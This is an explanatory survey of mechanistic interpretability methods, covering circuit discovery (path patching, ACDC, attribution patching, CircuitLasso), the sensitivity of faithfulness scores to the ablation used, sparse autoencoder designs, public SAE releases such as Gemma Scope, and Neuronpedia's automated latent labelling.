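| TransformerLens 3 | Functions attached at places with standard names | 9,000 language models at launch | Each architecture needs an adapter; no multi-processor option at launch |
| nnsight with NDIF | Ordinary code that refers to the model's own parts | Any PyTorch network, or large models on NDIF | Part names differ between models; no closed models |
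| pyvene | A description that can be saved and shared | PyTorch networks, including recurrent ones | Slower, with no multi-processor support in 2024 |

These libraries all use PyTorch, but some large teams do not. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, uses a framework called JAX. In a progress update, the team described its own tools for saving and changing activations.

By 2026 open-weight models had grown large enough that researchers needed faster tools for studying them. *vLLM-Lens*, a post released with code in a UK government repository, describes an add-on to vLLM, software that generates text from language models quickly. When its developers recorded activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model over 1,000 responses, the add-on was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's own code, 11 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens.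 However, they had tuned the add-on on the same machines, and a version of nnsight then in development matched it on one processor. The add-on can run probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, but it gives access only to the residual stream, and finding a circuit requires access to individual heads and MLPs.

### Path patching and ACDC

Patching an activation shows that a component matters but not which later components use it. Path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used on the indirect object identification circuit, tests one connection at a time. To find out whether head A in layer 3 affects the answer through head B in layer 8, a researcher does the following:

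1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, while holding every other head at its original value. Record what B would receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only B's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the connection from A to B matters. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. With the MLPs, this comes to about 32,000 connections. Wang and colleagues tested only those their earlier results pointed to.

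Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and removes connections:

1. Begin at the output and work backwards through the components.
2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the value from an altered prompt.
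3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Go on to the next connection, and stop when none are left to test.

With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the algorithm removes a connection if its removal raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

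Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name mover heads, which make the right answer less likely. Its results also depended on the threshold and on the measure used in step 3.

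Any method that deletes connections one by one can miss backup components. If two heads can each do the same job, removing the first doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of the tests.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

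ACDC needs a separate run of the model for nearly every connection. In 2023 Nanda described a cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation changes. For a small change, the effect is approximately

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

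where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, which differ by 0.5 and −1 between the runs, with gradients of 4 and 1. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. In the Paris example, where the whole gap is 6, this would be a score of about 0.17.

This takes far less compute because one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every activation at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to around four forward passes, compared with up to 32,000 for ACDC on GPT-2 small. Researchers call the version that scores connections edge attribution patching (EAP).

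The estimate treats the model as linear around one point, so it fails where the model is nonlinear. Take a neuron with a ReLU whose input is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching changes its output from 0 to 3, but the ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. A refinement called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. At inputs of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Multiplying this by the input change of 4 gives the correct answer, 3.

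### Circuits over large dictionaries

To avoid polysemantic components, many researchers would rather build circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders, which they hope each stand for a single concept. But there are far more latents than components, and two dictionaries of 16,000 latents each allow 256 million connections between them.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the latents' activations on many prompts. It then tries to predict each latent in a later layer as a weighted sum of the latents in an earlier one, by choosing the table of weights A that minimises

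‖Z_later − AᵀZ_earlier‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where Z_later and Z_earlier are the recorded activations. The first term is the squared prediction error and the second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The weights that remain are the circuit's connections, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. The method never needs a backward pass. It gives one circuit for a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

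A latent for travel writing and a later latent for Paris may often be active together even if the first has no influence on the second, so the method may mistake correlation for influence. Yin and colleagues accept this limit and aim to map which latents depend on which, without claiming to measure each connection's causal effect. They tested accuracy on 16 small models with known circuits and on the indirect-object task. The circuits were about as close to the known ones as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and took less time to compute. Those tests used ordinary model components. The evidence for sparse autoencoder latents is a case study on a grammar dataset and one practical task, where the method matched the accuracy of approaches that need more compute. The method does not always need less compute than EAP-IG, because the computation grows with the square of the number of places in the model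 that it covers.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers usually compare the candidate circuits these methods produce by their faithfulness, but the score depends on how they ablate, or switch off, the components outside the circuit. Three kinds of ablation are common. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation (used by Wang and colleagues) replaces it with an average over many prompts, and resampling replaces it with its value from another prompt. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to such choices. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit therefore depends on the ablation used as well as on the circuit.

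If a different ablation only raised or lowered every score, researchers could still use the scores to pick the best circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether the scores rank circuits correctly. They used four tasks with circuits that people had found in pretrained language models, and ten smaller models from the InterpBench collection, whose circuits are known because researchers built them in. For each task, they made many variants of the known circuit, all the same size, by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others.

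They then ranked each pair of circuits twice. The first ranking used faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts. The second used 100 new prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead. The second ranking always used resampling. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the variants for the four language-model tasks.

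| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym completion | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing a circuit by its score under zero ablation was no better than chance. When this method chose the wrong circuit, that circuit performed 25.5 percentage points worse on average than the one ranked below it.

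The figures for mean and zero ablation somewhat overstate the problem. The second test always used resampling, so they partly reflect disagreement between the ablation methods. Resampling gives the fairest comparison, and most errors under it were small. The median loss across the four tasks was 1 percentage point, or about one prompt in a hundred, and some of those reversals may be noise. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least 5 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

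Geng and colleagues next ran four automated methods 30 times each on every task: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. They made each method return a circuit the same size as the known one. The averages below are percentages on the new prompts.

| Task | Published circuit | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 99.0 | 94.7 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 85.6 |
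| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 98.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring completion | 34.0 | 36.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Acronym completion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 33.1 |

No method was best on every task. Edge-SP had the highest average on two tasks but did very badly on a third. A researcher who ran one method several times and kept the most faithful circuit would also sometimes keep a worse one. Under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 20.6% of the pairs from ACDC in the wrong order, 15.9% from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG and 13.2% from Edge-SP. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points, since most of these circuits performed similarly. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or the difference in probability gave similar error rates, and in 1,354 comparisons on the language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures.

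Their explanation is that an ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The heads still compute normally, but some of their inputs now come from another prompt, an average or nothing at all. A circuit can score well because it still works with these unusual inputs. To test this, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals that the ablation had removed, without changing the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Because they tried so many selections, this shows that a correction exists, but not that a typical selection would work.

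The corrections were often small, though. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing inputs was enough, which typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should explicitly record these supporting inputs and test whether the components that supply them belong in the circuit.

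## Sparse autoencoders and their public release

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give circuit methods an alternative to polysemantic neurons and attention heads. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually at one place in the model, while leaving the model unchanged. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is called a latent.

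### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write an SAE as two functions:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first is the encoder, which multiplies the activation x by a table of weights, adds a constant for each latent, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The list f holds the latents' values. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by that latent's value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Researchers call the set of directions the dictionary.

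In the earliest SAEs, σ is a ReLU and training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the M latents' values, weighted by the constant λ. Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than the activations have dimensions could rebuild the activations perfectly from arbitrary mixtures.

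To illustrate the steps, suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three latents, labelled "France" with direction (1, 0), "travel writing" with (0, 1) and "Python code" with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions and a constant of −0.1 for each latent, the decoder has no constant, and λ is 0.2. The activation is (2, 0.3).

1. The dot products of the activation with the three directions are 2, 0.3 and −1.44.
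2. Adding the constant gives 1.9, 0.2 and −1.54.
3. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the latents are 1.9, 0.2 and 0.
4. The decoder computes 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 0.2).
5. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the penalty is 0.2 × (1.9 + 0.2) = 0.42, so the loss is 0.44.

For this activation, the SAE's France feature is strongly active, its travel-writing feature is weakly active and its Python feature is inactive. Both nonzero values are slightly too low. With a constant of zero, the reconstruction would be perfect but the penalty would rise to 0.46, so the L1 loss favours the less accurate answer. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

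Real dictionaries work the same way with far more numbers. The residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers at each position, and Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for it with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents. In one typical case, about 50 latents are active at a time. Earlier papers call latents "features", which assumes that they match something the model represents.

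### What TopK and JumpReLU change

Most later designs are meant to keep the sparsity without the shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents at their full values and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the L1 penalty and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

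The table shows the latents' values in the small example for the original activation and for another with much more travel writing in it.

| Variant | Setting | Latents for (2, 0.3) | Latents for (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Constant of −0.1 | 1.9, 0.2, 0 | 1.9, 1.4, 0 |
| TopK | K = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Threshold of 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1.5, 0 |

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, so with K = 1 it drops the travel writing even when there is a lot of it. A variant called BatchTopK reduces this problem by sharing a budget of latents across many tokens. K also has to be close to the right value. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

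JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary. Its penalty, known as the L0 penalty, is λ times the number of active latents, so a large value adds no more to it than a small one. In the example, keeping the 0.3 of travel writing would add 0.2 to the penalty, while dropping it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the error, so dropping it is better. The count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient, and Lieberum and colleagues had to use an approximate gradient to learn the thresholds during training.

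These designs perform fairly similarly. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it gave slightly better reconstructions at a given sparsity, but human raters found its latents about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs and those of Gated SAEs, a design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

All these variants also keep the simple encoder, which may not pick the best latents for an activation. In its 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept the trained dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower search for the latents' values. Dictionaries from SAEs with many active latents were better than those from sparser SAEs, even when the search could use only a few latents.

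### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made SAEs popular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open-weight models. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it and then use the description to predict its activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

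In the early layers, SAE latents scored well above single coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 one of the decompositions did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better. Scores also varied widely among the first five latents in one dictionary. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for actions scored −0.11, which means its description was worse than having none.

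Cunningham and colleagues also used the indirect object identification task to test whether the latents affected the model's output. They patched latents from a sentence with one name into a run on a sentence with another. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components, a standard way of splitting up data, to move the model's predictions equally far towards those for the other sentence.

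In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic the following month, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to several features can give a lower loss than responding to one. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the input always has exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds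 to A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The team concluded that they would have to separate the features after training.

The most detailed example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying neurons would have missed the latent. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. This is some evidence for universality, though the two models had the same design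 and training data.

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Many latents were abstract, and some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text.

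One latent responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other mistakes in code, including division by zero. When the team set it to three times its maximum value while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. These interventions are much stronger evidence of what the latent represents than a list of texts that activate it, although the team chose the example because it was interesting.

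In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced TopK SAEs for language models. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. In Anthropic's earlier dictionary of 34 million latents, 65% were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens and so wasted capacity. Gao and colleagues kept the number of dead latents low even in their largest dictionaries. They also found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents and compute.

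Within nine months, researchers had gone from training SAEs on models with tens of millions of parameters to training them on two of the leading commercial models. Both models were private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments.

### Lost information

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and what it leaves out can affect the model's predictions. Researchers measure this by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that their main dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, while their largest, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5%. They warned against reading much into these percentages, since each further point is likely to need many more latents.

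The loss was more serious in a large model. OpenAI reported that passing GPT-4's activations through its SAE made the model perform about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Some of what makes GPT-4 better than that weaker model is therefore in the SAE's reconstruction error, which the latents do not explain.

The effect of an SAE's errors also depends on where in the model it is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs left a roughly similar share of the variance unexplained in the residual stream and in the outputs of MLP and attention layers, but that errors in the residual stream did more damage to the model's predictions. Every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of it.

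The information that sparse autoencoders miss includes whole concepts. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of the variance. The model could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was in the training text. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. A combination of latents may still capture a concept that lacks its own, as when one for large non-capital cities and one for New York State together identify New York City, but someone searching for a single New York City latent would not find one.

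### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and their 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The team understood the third only after they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. Their 16,384-latent dictionary had many more base64 latents.

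Splitting can reveal real structure, as it did here, but it also means that the number of latents is not a count of the model's concepts. The number depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as dictionary size grew. Switching off one of the San Francisco latents in the largest dictionary may therefore remove only a small part of what the model represents about the city. Adding latents also doesn't always widen coverage. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

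### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using the first letters of words. A latent that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also carries the information about its first letter. Someone who checks only the words that activate the first latent will miss this, since they all start with S.

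The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), and whatever else is special about "short" has the direction (0, 1), so that the activation on "short" is (1, 1). An SAE can represent it in two ways:

- *Two latents.* Each has the value 1. The reconstruction is exact, the L1 penalty is 2λ, and the L0 penalty is also 2λ.
- *One latent.* The "short" latent learns the direction (0.71, 0.71) and has the value 1.41. The reconstruction is again exact, but the L1 penalty is 1.41λ and the L0 penalty is λ.

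Both penalties favour the single latent, so switching from L1 to JumpReLU or TopK does not remove the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent. This matters for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because a latent for deception that does not activate on one common kind of deception would still pass most checks.

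Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs for language models in an attempt to fix both faults. The dictionaries are nested like Russian dolls. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from the first few latents alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The first latents must therefore give a rough reconstruction without the specialised ones.

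In the same example, let the first group contain only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the latent has the value 1, the error is 1. The full dictionary's reconstruction is exact in both cases. With an L0 penalty, the total loss is 2 + λ if the general latent is absorbed and 1 + 2λ if it stays active, so training keeps it active as long as λ is below 1. In general, the drawback of this method is a slightly worse reconstruction from the full dictionary.

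### SAELens and the first open dictionaries

Once somebody has trained an SAE, using it takes little compute. SAELens, an open-source library that Joseph Bloom started, handles both training and loading. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page shows the SAELens command for loading an SAE, which takes the name of a release and the name of an SAE within it. The SAE name in the page's example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, is also TransformerLens's name for a place in the model, so a researcher can see from it which activations to record. The example release is Bloom's set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, which came out in early 2024 and covers the residual stream at every layer, with 24,576 latents at each place.

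SAELens has also become a place to compare SAE designs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that the library had added a test with about 16,000 artificial features, along with results for five designs. Because researchers know these features in advance, they can check directly whether an SAE recovers them, which they can't do in a language model.

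### Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2

By 2024, GPT-2 small was five years old, and most academic groups could not train SAEs throughout a newer model. Three later releases provided SAEs for newer models, at far more locations within them.

| Release | Models | Layers | SAEs | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting different sparsity levels | 16,000 to 1 million |
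| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 256 | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | 2,256 in the standard set, and as many again for the chat models | 16,000 to 1 million |

Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope for research that needs SAEs on more than one layer, such as circuit analysis. It includes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or some 22 million gigabytes. For one place in one layer, 8 billion activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, at 4 bytes a number, take up about 100 tebibytes. Keeping the activations for up to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating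 them once with the model, and the team needed them repeatedly to train SAEs with different settings.

Lieberum and colleagues released the weights under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence. Most of the SAEs were trained on the base models, but they worked nearly as well on the 9B chat model, so users didn't need a second full set. Researchers soon used Gemma Scope to scrutinise SAEs. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in its dictionaries, and in 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used it to test whether latents make better classifiers than ordinary probes.

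OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, released Llama Scope two months later. Its SAEs cover four places in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, come in two dictionary sizes, and use a modified TopK design. They let researchers check whether a result from Gemma also held in a model from another company. The group has since gone beyond SAEs, and Lin and colleagues describe its 2026 tools for Qwen3-1.7B, which also break attention into sparse parts.

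*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to five sizes of Gemma 3. The standard set has two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels for each of three places in every layer. Four layers in each model have a wider range, with up to a million latents in the residual stream. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer, and SAEs that span several layers. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0.

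According to Endigest, an automated summary service for technology announcements, Gemma Scope 2 stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. That is about five times as much data as the first release. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that the team had by then deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, but the release put more emphasis on chat models and included a version of every SAE for them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents the suite as a way to trace how a model's internal representations connect to its behaviour.

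### How users inherit a fault

A fault in Gemma Scope affects everyone who uses it, whereas a bad training run affected only one paper when each team trained its own SAE. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several kinds of text and found that they did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspected this was because they had trained the SAEs on mostly English text. A researcher who uses these SAEs to compare how Gemma 2 represents English and Finnish could mistake a weakness in the SAEs for a property of the model.

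Shared faults also make results look more independent than they are. If ten teams search the same dictionary for a latent and none finds it, their results are evidence about only one training run. To show that the model lacks the concept, at least some of them would have to use another method, such as a linear probe on the original activations. Teams that agree on a positive result may also be less independent than they seem, since they may all be relying on a latent with the same gap.

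The releases let researchers check, to some extent, whether a result depends on the particular dictionary used. For one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at six sizes, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, so that others could study feature splitting. A researcher can also repeat an experiment at several sizes and see whether the conclusion changes. For selected layers, Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs that differ only in their random seed, but only for one combination of size and sparsity. These checks do not catch a fault that all the dictionaries share, such as too little training text in a particular language.

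Few users can repair such a fault themselves, because retraining the full set would take as much compute and storage as Google used. Most have to wait for the next release. The first Gemma Scope had some latents that were active on a large share of tokens and so were unlikely to stand for anything specific. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on such latents, which could eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, but they list whether it resolves splitting as an open question. These changes came 16 months after the original release and apply only to Gemma 3, so researchers still working on Gemma 2 have the old dictionaries.

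## Feature browsers and automatic labels

The dictionaries in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope contain many millions of latents, each identified only by a number. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher has to run text through the model and read the passages where the latent is active. Neuronpedia, a public website, has already collected these passages for many latents and gives each latent its own page, much as OpenAI's Microscope did for neurons in vision models.

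### One latent, from numbers to a web page

One example is latent 24,299 in Joseph Bloom's first sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 small. This SAE reads the residual stream as it enters the first layer, where each token has a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder turns these numbers into one value for the latent, and that value is usually zero. In the 24,576 passages of web text that Neuronpedia used, each 128 tokens long, the latent was active on about 660 of 3.1 million tokens, or 0.021%.

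A latent's page shows the passages that activated it most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. It also has a histogram of the latent's nonzero activations, so a visitor can see whether the strong ones are typical or a small minority.

The next item is a list of the tokens the latent promotes. Software calculates it by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the table that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits. For latent 24,299, "dense" comes first with 3.57, followed by "densely" with 2.20. "Sparse", "thick" and "lush" are also in the top ten. This calculation skips the 12 layers between the latent and the logits. GPT-2 also uses the same token vectors for input and output, so for a latent this early, the list mostly shows words with similar vectors, which would explain why "sparse" is on it.

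The page also has two machine-written labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "references to high density or concentration", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to population density and its implications". The second can't be right, because no attention head has run at this point. The residual stream contains only the current token and its position, so the latent cannot distinguish a dense population from dense fog.

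Visitors can also type in their own text to see where a latent is active, or use the latent to steer the model. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction, scaled by a strength the user chooses, to the residual stream while the model generates text. Unlike the passages and labels, steering tests how that direction affects the output.

### Who built Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It began as a game with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players explained neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and, with Bloom's guidance, turned the site into a research platform for SAEs. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) mentions a year of funding from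 the charitable Long Term Future Fund.

Lin made Neuronpedia's code open source on 31 March 2025 and released more than 4 terabytes of data. The site then covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other features and over 50 million explanations. By late November 2026 it listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Lin runs the site through an organisation called Decode Research. The site's other supporters include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Manifund and Anthropic, which also publishes some of its own tools there.

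### How a language model labels a latent

Nobody could write 50 million explanations by hand. The standard method, which Cunningham and colleagues used to score their latents, comes from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the neuron or latent is active.
2. Show a second model, the explainer, some of the active passages with the activation values, and ask for a short explanation.
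3. Give a third model, the simulator, only the explanation and some passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token. The explainer and simulator can be the same model, as they were in this study.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the five tokens of "The dense fog grew thick" have activations of 0, 10, 0, 0 and 4. The simulator uses the label "high density" to predict 0, 10, 5, 0 and 5. The correlation is 0.87, which is high even though the simulator wrongly predicted activation on "fog". Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale.

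Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that use less compute by treating a label as a classifier. In detection, the scoring model reads the label and five passages at a time and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

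The table shows their estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each.

| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the Llama prices, scoring all 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $200,000 with detection and $6.4 million with token-by-token simulation. The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models do not provide. Writing the labels costs much less than scoring them, at about $200 per million latents.

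Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the latent, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that did not. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. These are the median scores:

| What they labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons (the 32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
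| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SAE, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |

SAE latents were therefore much easier to label than neurons. Human-written labels for 100 latents scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as machine-written labels. On simulation, the human-written labels did somewhat better, scoring 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B's, which fits with the success of Neuronpedia's players.

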